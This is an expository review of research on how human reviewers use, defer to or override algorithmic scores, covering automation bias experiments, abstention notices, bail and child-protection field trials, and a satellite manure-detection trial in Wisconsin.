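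Suppose half of an old model's flags are false and the reviewer catches 95% of the false ones. In 1,000 flags, 25 false ones get through. A new model cuts the number of false flags from 500 to 20, but the reviewer, who now seldom sees one, catches only 70% of them, so six get through. The new model is still much better for drivers, but an agency that assumed the reviewer would still catch 95% would expect only one wrongful penalty.

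The change also affects when the system should defer. A reviewer who confirms flags more readily will also dismiss fewer real violations. If this reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of innocent cases and misses 5% of violations, deferring is worthwhile between 0.81 and 0.96, rather than between 0.54 and 0.96, at the same costs as before. For the passenger at 0.83, the expected loss from deferring rises from 0.45 to 0.75, slightly below the 0.83 from dismissing the case.

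### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An agency can hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded a view. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* compared this with other designs in two tasks, one in which 1,156 people assessed defendants and another in which 732 assessed loan applicants. Participants' scores were one minus the Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1 (perfect).

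| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---:|---:|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's prediction shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Prediction shown, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Own judgment first, then the prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Judging each case before seeing the model's prediction gave the best results of any design that involved a person, but the model alone did better. The gain was small. Answering 30% for every defendant would have scored 0.781. Some of the gain came from practice, because participants who had seen the model's predictions on earlier cases made better initial judgments on later ones.

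Judging first also seemed to reduce racial bias. With the ordinary display, participants' estimates differed from the model's in a way that was less favourable to Black defendants than to white defendants, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. When participants judged first, the gap was 0.6 points. Green and Chen report an even larger reduction in the racial gap in the model's influence. However, they measured influence from each person's own first answer in this design and from a group average in the others, so the influence figures are not strictly comparable.

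Recording a first view means that reviewers decide every case twice. If the first view took five seconds, recording one for each of the 2.7 million assessments that Queensland's model flagged in 2024 would take about 3,750 hours, or a year's work for two full-time staff. Stricter designs force reviewers to reason by making them wait for the recommendation or write down their reasons before they see it. These designs would take longer, and reviewers may find them irritating.

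### Warnings, second reviewers and explanations

Telling people to check a machine's recommendations helps less than one might hope. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several safeguards against automation bias. She told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught others about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

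The prompt did not significantly reduce the number of false instructions students followed. Those who had to verify followed an average of 3.31 out of six, compared with 3.84 for those who could verify but didn't have to. Learning about automation bias reduced the average to 2.59, which is still 43% of the false instructions. None of the safeguards reduced errors of omission. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, showing users ratings on several factors instead of a single score helped, but stressing that they were responsible for the final decision did not.

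Skitka also had some of the students work in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as students working alone. This is a reason for caution about the double review at Queensland's revenue office. But Skitka's pairs shared a screen, and the second student also had to solve arithmetic problems. Two reviewers who work separately, without seeing each other's answers, could do better. If each upheld 30% of false flags and their mistakes were unrelated, both would uphold the same false flag only 9% of the time. The second review would catch no additional errors if the same pictures fooled both reviewers.

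Explanations of the model's output have had mixed results. They had no effect on trust among the Dutch police officers, and Green and Chen's participants were no more accurate when they could see which facts had raised or lowered a prediction. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) reviews experiments that suggest why. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, correct or not. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that showing how much each feature counted had this effect, whereas showing examples improved decisions enough for people and AI together to outperform either alone. In a 2025 experiment with language models, Kim and colleagues found that people told right answers from wrong ones better when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

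An explanation is therefore useful if the reviewer can test it. When a system flags a passenger as unbelted, it could show an enlarged view of the chest and the result of a search for an exemption. A statement that the shoulder area contributed 40% of the score gives the reviewer nothing to verify.

### Planted test cases

Airport security uses a different remedy. Software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. An enforcement agency could similarly mark some pictures of belted passengers as violations and mix them in with its other flags. This would show how many false flags its reviewers catch and also make false flags less rare.

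In the queue with 20 false flags in 1,000, the agency would need to plant 89 more to raise their share to 10%. Reviewing the planted flags would take about seven and a half minutes at five seconds a picture, or 89 hours for benefit files that take an hour each. If the reviewer upheld 30% of them, the agency could estimate the reviewer's true rate of upholding false flags at about 20% to 40%. The number of overrides in ordinary work is much less informative. A perfect reviewer would override 2% of the flags in this queue and a rubber-stamping one almost none, and that difference is easy to mistake for a change in the model.

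The planted pictures have to resemble the model's real mistakes, because someone who catches every obviously belted passenger may still miss a dark belt on a dark coat. The agency also has to remove the planted cases before it sends any notices.

None of the experiments described here tested planted cases, but Green and Chen's results are a reason to be careful about feedback. When they told participants the true outcome after each prediction, accuracy fell in both tasks. Participants answered 0% or 100% more often, apparently because every outcome they saw was a yes or no. A planted seatbelt picture has a definite answer, so feedback on it should be less misleading. The risk is greater when reviewers estimate probabilities, such as the chance that an audit will find unpaid tax.

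### What laboratory tasks leave out

Many of these participants were students or online workers. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* questions whether people who see a risk score and a few sentences about a case can stand in for judges. But professional experience may not protect people from being misled by wrong recommendations. Wrong suggestions from software have made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

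The tasks are also narrower than the decisions they represent. Green and Chen's participants earned more for accurate predictions, but a judge deciding on release has to weigh the risk against the defendant's liberty. Green and Chen point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020) that better predictions may not lead to better decisions if a score makes people focus on risk at the expense of other values. A benefits officer similarly has to consider whether an overpayment was an honest mistake and how stopping payments would affect the family.

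Officials' incentives and knowledge could strengthen or weaken automation bias. Officials with a target for cases closed have a reason to agree with the model if an override requires a written explanation and a confirmation takes one click. Those who expect blame for overriding a correct flag, but not for upholding a false one, have another reason to agree. Officials may be less inclined to agree if they know local facts that the model lacks or may have to defend their decisions on appeal. An agency therefore cannot use the laboratory error rates to predict how often its own staff will uphold false flags.

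The ranking of designs may carry over better, because the same designs tended to do well in both of Green and Chen's tasks, although both used online workers whose only stake was a small bonus. The experiments were also short. Skitka's students flew for little more than an hour, and half of the participants in Green and Chen's first experiment took no more than 12 minutes to read the instructions, assess all 25 defendants and complete the questionnaires. Neither experiment could measure how closely someone checks a flag after months of confirming nearly all of them.

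## Experiments on people told that the machine has abstained

Most estimates of how well deferral works assume that people decide deferred cases as they would if no machine were involved. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually simulate the combined system by collecting people's unaided decisions on every case, then using the model's answers where it would have answered and the human decisions elsewhere. But a reviewer who knows that a model has examined a case and given no answer has information that those people lacked.

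### A deferral notice on wildlife photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of the pictures contain no animal. A model scored each picture for the presence of an animal, and a rule deferred the roughly 1% whose scores fell in a middle band. The model was correct on 98% of the pictures that were not deferred and 58% of those that were.

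Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online. Each person judged 80 deferred pictures, 20 under each of four conditions, and the model's prediction was right for half of the 80. The researchers report the first two accuracies below directly, and the other two follow from their averages.

| Shown with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| Notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
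| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people only that the machine had abstained raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think people inferred that the pictures were difficult and concentrated harder, and they suggest timing the answers in future experiments to test this.

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. On pictures the model got wrong, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance and 8.7 points lower than with no message. On pictures the model got right, the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. The effects differ in size because people and the model tended to find the same pictures hard. Without any message, people already agreed with about 70% of the model's correct predictions, which left little room for improvement. They agreed with only 45% of its wrong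 predictions, so there were more answers that the prediction could change for the worse.

If those two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would improve accuracy only when the model was right more than 63% of the time, since 8.7 / (8.7 + 5.1) = 0.63. A rule that defers the model's least certain cases will often select cases where the model's accuracy is below that level.

The condition with no message only approximates working without a machine, because every participant had practised with the AI and saw its messages on other pictures. They may have assumed that a picture without a message was an easy one. The experiment therefore shows that the wording of a deferral matters, but it doesn't show how people would have decided if they had never heard of the model. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti pictures also did better with the notice, though Bondi and colleagues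 doubt that the same pattern will hold for other data or levels of expertise.

### Clinicians who saw some predictions but not others

Jabbour and colleagues measured people's decisions before introducing any AI. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for cases of acute respiratory failure, which were based on 45 real patients. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can each cause the condition, alone or together, so every case required three treatment decisions.

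Each clinician treated three patients unaided and then six with AI. One group saw the model's predictions for all three diseases. For the other group, the system withheld some predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. These are the results for the predictions that the system identified as potentially harmful:

| | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
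| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

A false positive here means treating a disease the patient did not have, and a false negative means leaving a real one untreated. Withholding the predictions returned false positives to their original level but left false negatives 11 points higher than when clinicians worked alone. That increase was statistically significant, but the remaining gap in accuracy, 55% with predictions withheld against 62% for clinicians alone, was not.

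When the model was wrong about a patient who had a disease, it gave that disease a low score. Clinicians were as likely to miss the disease when this score was hidden as when it was shown. They may have taken the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to pass a check that they understood the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases with visible predictions came to mind more easily.

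False positives did not fall, as they would have if clinicians had simply become less inclined to treat. Working alone, clinicians treated 69% of the diseases that were present and 40% of those that were absent, a difference of 29 points. With the predictions withheld, the difference was 17 points, so they had become worse at telling present diseases from absent ones. Tiredness may explain some of this decline, because everyone treated the unaided cases first.

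Clinicians who had never used a decision support tool accounted for most of the extra false negatives. Their false negative rate rose by 13 points, compared with 2 points for those with experience. Experience might help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred. Bondi and colleagues suppose that people concentrate harder on cases that seem difficult, but any such effect was not enough to restore accuracy here.

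The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions. Almost all of these were wrong, but the researchers included a few correct ones, about 11% of those withheld, to imitate an imperfect system. This design separates the effect of the deferral message from the quality of the deferral rule. A system in actual use would not have the diagnoses in advance, so it would show more wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones.

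A difference between the two tasks may explain their results. Participants answered one question about each Serengeti picture, and the model either gave a prediction or did not. The clinicians answered three questions about each patient and often saw the model's answers to some of them, which made a missing answer easier to misread. Bondi and colleagues also tested mostly laypeople and reported overall accuracy, which could conceal a rise in one kind of error.

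### Effects on other cases

Deferral can also affect reviewers through the mix of cases it sends them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that standard deferral rules send people a disproportionate share of whichever class was rare in training. On a set of chest X-rays, rules that deferred 10% of all cases deferred 38% to 48% of the rare class.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People who received a lopsided mix made more mistakes on the more common class, whichever that was, whereas the prevalence effect would predict more mistakes on the rare one. The researchers think participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their own judgment after many identical answers, as students do when every answer on a test seems to be B. An agency could tell reviewers roughly what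 share of deferred cases are violations, although the experiment did not test this remedy.

A system that sometimes abstains may also change how people treat the advice it gives. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI advised on all eight. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four, chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

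Among people who rated themselves most expert in finance, acceptance of that final advice was 53.3% if the AI had abstained earlier and 38.2% if it had not. Among everyone else, it was 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Abstention seemed to make experts more receptive by sparing them some of the work of weighing advice. But the AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment cannot show whether they would also have accepted more bad advice. An agency would benefit from experienced reviewers becoming more willing to uphold flags only if most of those flags were correct.

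### When to automate, assist or leave the person alone

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how to divide fact-checking between people and GPT-4o, which estimated the probability that a statement was true. They calibrated the estimates against known answers. First, 1,501 people judged statements after seeing the estimate, and could also search the web. This showed how accurate people were at each value of the estimate. The researchers used the results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested them on another 2,000 people.

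| Who decides | AI's estimate shown to people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| AI decides if confident, people decide the rest | No | 74.7% |
| AI decides if confident, people decide the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

The best design automated decisions on statements with an AI estimate below 0.33 or above 0.69. In those ranges, people who saw the estimate did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 1 than when it was 0.5. Between the cut-offs, people did better than the AI. When the estimate was 0.5, for example, they were right 62% of the time.

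Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the remaining cases made no detectable difference to accuracy (74.9% against 74.7%). When people had to decide every case, showing them the estimates raised accuracy by 3.5 points. On these results, an organisation should automate the confident cases if it can, and it can let people decide the rest without the AI's estimates. If it cannot automate, it should show people the estimates.

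These experiments also bear on the assumption that deferral leaves people's decisions unchanged. Participants who did not see individual estimates still knew what share of the statements sent to them were true. Agarwal and colleagues considered a rule that automates only statements with an estimate above 0.58. Predicted accuracy on the remaining statements was 61.2% based on people's earlier unaided decisions, and 65.3% after allowing for their knowledge that fewer of these statements were true. The researchers did not test this rule, but their predictions for the designs they did test were within 1.6 points of the results.

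A better model leaves less for people to do. In a 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The share of statements that the best design sends to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and that design's advantage over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. The new figures assume that people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

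The cut-offs weight both kinds of error equally, so an enforcement agency could not copy them. It could still use the method if it measured wrongful confirmations and missed violations separately at each score.

An agency that wants a person to make every decision can still choose when to show the model's score. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes this from deferral, because it changes what the person sees but not who decides. The paper describes an experiment by Noti and Chen (2023) on pretrial risk assessment, in which people first made their own estimate. A system then revealed the risk score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the estimate. People made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score.

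### Possible lessons for enforcement

None of these experiments involved enforcement officials, so what follows is inference. The clinicians' results suggest that a reviewer may take a model's abstention to mean "no violation". The risk is probably greatest where the model checks one record for several things, as Queensland's does for phones and seatbelts. If such a model flagged a phone and abstained on the seatbelt, a reviewer might focus on the phone and miss a seatbelt violation. A reviewer could also make the opposite mistake where the model clears most pictures on its own, and assume that any picture reaching a person must be suspicious.

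Either reaction could make reviewers less useful than their unaided record suggests. Suppose an agency's reviewers, working alone, err at the same rates as the clinicians, wrongly confirming 40% of innocent cases and missing 31% of violations. These rates add up to 0.71, below the 0.78 at which review stops being worthwhile at the costs used earlier. If the deferral message raised the rates to 41% and 42%, the sum would be 0.83, and the agency would do better without the reviewers.

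Perhaps reviewers should also not see the model's guess on deferred cases. The Serengeti results support this most clearly for cases where the model is little better than chance, but an agency that counts wrongful penalties heavily will also defer cases where the model is fairly sure. Suppose it defers 1,000 pictures scored 0.83, of which 830 show violations. If telling reviewers that the model predicts a violation had the same effects as in the Serengeti experiment, they would correctly confirm about 42 more violations and wrongly find violations by about 15 more innocent drivers. Overall accuracy would rise, but if a wrongful penalty counts ten times as much as a missed violation, the extra wrongful penalties would add 150 to the total loss and the extra confirmed violations would subtract only 42.

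In the fact-checking results, showing a calibrated probability on delegated statements did no measurable harm, which makes the case for hiding the guess less certain. A probability such as 0.57 may mislead people less than a bare "no animal present". Reviewers could also see the guess after recording their own view, the order that worked best in Green and Chen's experiments. To choose between these designs, an agency could randomly vary the message on cases with known answers and count each kind of error separately.

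## Field studies of officials free to override a score

Most of the experiments described so far used invented or closed cases. Field studies follow officials who see a score, may ignore it, and make decisions that take effect. Much of this research concerns bail in the United States, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant before trial and on what terms. Researchers disagree about whether judges who override the score more often correct mistakes or make them.

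### A randomised trial of bail scores

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only for even-numbered cases. The PSA uses the defendant's age and criminal record to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime. It came with a recommendation for either a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or cash bail, which requires a deposit. In all cases, the judge had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

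The first analysis covered 1,891 cases, each followed for a year:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The share of signature bonds stayed steady, but some individual decisions did change. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in 70% of cases when the judge did not see them and 76% when the judge did. The judge became stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, and the two changes cancelled out. The judge still overrode about a quarter of the recommendations, mostly by granting a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail.

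It is hard to tell whether the PSA made decisions more accurate because nobody knows how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, which is known as the selective labels problem. But the numbering put similar defendants in both groups, so if the judge gives signature bonds to more of the harmless defendants in one group, fewer harmless defendants in that group face cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups, though not the total in each, and they found no significant difference.

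They also estimated that the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They could calculate only a range for this, because the PSA would have released some defendants whom the judge did not.

### What the null result leaves open

On the raw counts for new criminal activity, the PSA reduced mistaken decisions by 1.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 9 points to an increase of 5 or 6. This null result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but the trial could have missed a smaller, useful one.

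Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?* that the Dane County analysis also evaluated only one judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County cases to simulate how the estimated effect would change with judges who respond differently to the score. The judge may also have learned from the even-numbered cases what the PSA treats as risky and used that in the odd-numbered cases, which would make the two groups look more alike.

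The full trial, reported by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, did find a modest but statistically significant shift in decisions towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But the trial found no significant change in new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

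Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that 5% applies to the group with a score of 5, changing the decision for 13% of them would alter the behaviour of fewer than one in 100. So even if the score had been good and officials had followed it, it would have had little effect on crime. A trial of seatbelt reviewers would avoid this problem, because the agency could check whether each fine was correct.

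In Utah, judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases that judges decided on paper, without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges imposed cash bail about 80% of the time if they did not see the recommendation and about 72% of the time if they did. Whether the PSA improved decisions depends partly on how much harm one assigns to cash bail itself. The greater that harm, the better the decisions made with the PSA look.

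### Judges' overrides compared with the score

In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In an earlier version, they reported that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They attributed the lack of benefit partly to judges' discretion. Ben-Michael and colleagues list the paper among studies that estimate a tool's effect from score cut-offs or from its phased introduction in courts.

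Judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. This looks like a mistake if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but a judge may also consider a young person less to blame, and the score does not measure blame.

Bail decisions are a cleaner test where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied one such city in the mid-Atlantic. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that judges would not look worse just for being more lenient.

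Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released commit misconduct. The algorithm would instead release the 80% with the lowest scores, including some whom this judge detained. Nobody knows how those detainees would have behaved, but we can estimate the misconduct rate for the whole low-scoring group because the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more of that group than others. If the misconduct rate among released low scorers is 12% for judges who release 70% of them, 13% for judges who release 80% and 14% for judges who release 90%, it should be about 15% if all of them were released. In this invented example, the judge's overrides add 3 percentage points to the misconduct rate.

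In the actual data, judges' overrides added 2.4 points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have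 worked in law enforcement.

Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, also found signs that judges rely on scores too little. Judges who usually followed release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, with no difference in reoffending. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more often. If both groups of judges saw similar defendants, those who seldom followed release recommendations were detaining many people without reducing reoffending.

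### Recommendations and blame

A recommendation can also change a decision by changing who gets blamed if it goes wrong. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. Judges could already learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, and the calculation of risk stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could therefore separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

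Albright used about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, with high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the comparison group. A second analysis covered defendants close to the high-risk cut-off. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before. After allowing for that, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

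Judges probably became more lenient because they could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was already obvious. Before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32% of all cases, so even after a 50% rise they still overrode roughly half of the new recommendations. To do so, they only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

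Public pressure can make officials follow a score more often without using it better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before their re-election votes, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

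### Child protection workers

Social workers who screen reports of child abuse have a better record of overriding scores. A software fault at one hotline caused a tool to display some incorrect risk scores, which let Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova test whether staff noticed. Decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but workers were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, and note that it held even though overrides required a supervisor's approval. The findings show that workers could tell some wrong scores from correct ones, but they don't establish that workers caught most of the wrong ones.

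Lee and colleagues also cite research by Cheng and colleagues in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation. Workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. Proving that workers investigated the right families would require evidence about what happened to the children, not just a smaller gap.

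Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk that a child would be removed to foster care within two years. Teams did not have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

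Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases were handled by teams with access to the score. The overall rate of investigation did not change, so the benefit seems to have come from investigating different families. Teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, because the score summarised a family's history, they could focus more on the current allegation and recent changes at home. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

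Access to the score also roughly halved the gaps in harm between children by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but these estimates were not statistically significant, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The evidence was clearer that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, whom teams without it investigated unusually often.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that workers using the score would probably do better than the algorithm alone, both in protecting children and in avoiding disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income families. The evidence for giving workers the score is stronger than the evidence for leaving the decision to them, because the trial randomised only access to the score.

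### Why overrides help in some places and hurt in others

The court studies suggest that officials override scores too often and badly, which is a reason to make overrides harder. But officials in the child protection studies seem to catch errors and add missing facts, which supports giving them time and information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of mostly American research on courts, concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing and that judges override them often. It finds little evidence on when overrides help, so it does not resolve the conflict between the two sets of studies.

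In their framework, a judge knows things that the score omits. Some are relevant, and others are noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own fatigue. An override improves a decision only if the relevant facts outweigh the noise. There should be room for improvement, because the bail scores in one review ranked a defendant who went on to commit misconduct above one who didn't in only 64% to 73% of comparisons. Most of the judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied still failed to improve on a score, so extra information is not enough by itself.

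Information that officials have and the score lacks probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of studies. The child protection score in Grimon and Mills's trial came from past records, while the teams also had the new allegation, which was often the most important fact. Bail judges have extra information too, but many give weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. A seatbelt reviewer who can check the exemption register is in a similar position to the child protection teams.

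Working conditions may also matter. Kentucky judges decided within minutes, after a phone call. The child protection teams also had only minutes for each family, but they divided up the record searches and discussed each case together. The score seems to have saved them effort, and it did more to reduce disparities in larger teams. Team size was not randomised, so the comparison by team size is only suggestive.

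Feedback is poor in both settings. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but can't learn that a detained one would have behaved well. A social worker may never hear again about a family the team decided not to investigate. This one-sided feedback could make judges too harsh, especially when they expect blame for only one kind of mistake, but it doesn't easily explain why social workers did better.

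The studies disagree partly because they measured overrides against different outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used the outcome the algorithm was built to predict. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which the algorithm was not trained on, so workers could do well by pursuing aims that the score left out. Similarly, an agency that counts only confirmed violations would rate a reviewer poorly for dismissing flags because a legal exemption applies.

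The harm a careless override can do also depends on its direction. Bail judges can override a score to detain someone as well as to release them, so a careless judge can harm people whom the score would have spared. Reviewers in Queensland's camera system can override a flag only by dismissing it, so a careless override there cannot fine an innocent driver. An agency worried about bad overrides could therefore restrict overrides that impose a penalty and leave reviewers free to dismiss. It should also measure each reviewer separately, since a rule based on the average would have stopped the best 10% of judges from improving on the algorithm.

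### Measuring how far a score moves a decision

An agency can measure how much its reviewers depend on a score even when it doesn't know the right answers. Lee and colleagues did this at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different past data. The models predicted admission about equally well but placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see, and no applicant was assigned a score from a model known to be worse.

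They call the resulting measure algorithmic sensitivity. For applicants on whom the models disagree,

sensitivity = admission rate when officers see the higher score − admission rate when they see the lower one.

A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the models' scores differed substantially. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide with no cut-off. Kentucky's explicit recommendations had a much larger effect, although the two settings differ in many other ways.

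An enforcement agency could take 1,000 pictures that one model flags and an equally accurate model clears, and show reviewers one model's answer for each picture, chosen at random. If reviewers found a violation in 60% of the pictures marked as flagged and 45% of those marked as cleared, their sensitivity to the model's answer would be 15 percentage points, give or take about 6. If they rubber-stamped the answers, the figure would be near 100. A figure near zero could mean that reviewers weigh the evidence for themselves or that they ignore the model even when it is right, so the agency would also need to establish whether some of the pictures actually show violations. It should run the test on closed cases, because otherwise some drivers would be fined only because of which answer the reviewer saw.

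## A satellite trial checked on the ground in Wisconsin

Bail judges and social workers can rarely find out whether a score was right about a particular person, but a satellite model's flag is easier to check because someone can drive to the field and look. In February and March 2023, Wisconsin's environmental regulator (the Department of Natural Resources) and a Chicago advocacy group (the Environmental Law & Policy Center) did this in Wisconsin with a model that detects manure on snow. The model was built by Stanford University's RegLab, which develops and tests technology with public agencies.

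### The rules and the detector

Farmers use manure as fertiliser, but in winter frozen soil absorbs little of it and no crop takes up the nutrients. Melting snow can then wash the manure into streams and wells. Wisconsin DNR's *NR 243*, a guide to the state's rules, cites runoff, fish kills and damage to wells as the reasons for restricting winter spreading.

The restrictions apply to farms with at least 1,000 "animal units", equivalent to 714 dairy cows. In February and March, these farms may not spread solid manure on the surface of frozen or snow-covered ground, though they may still spread it on a light frost with less than an inch of snow. They may not spread liquid manure on the surface during those months unless it has frozen and they cannot move it into storage. Smaller farms are generally exempt. The regulator has relied mainly on farms' own reports and public complaints to enforce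 the rules, although many fields are not visible from a road.

To build the detector described in *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* (2022), Chugg, Rothbacher and colleagues bought near-daily satellite pictures with pixels 3 metres across. The pictures are too coarse for fine detail, but they show the dark streaks that a manure spreader leaves on snow. Students and staff searched pictures of 330 large farms, with at least two people labelling each picture, and marked 1,813 instances of manure at 96 sites. The researchers used these examples to retrain YOLOv5, an existing program for finding objects in photographs. The retrained program draws a box around each suspected patch of manure and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1.

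The people labelling the pictures found earlier pictures of the same place very helpful, because those would show a hedge but not manure that had only just appeared. The detector processes one picture at a time. Chugg and colleagues also built a model that compared two pictures, but it did worse.

### Two ways of checking flags

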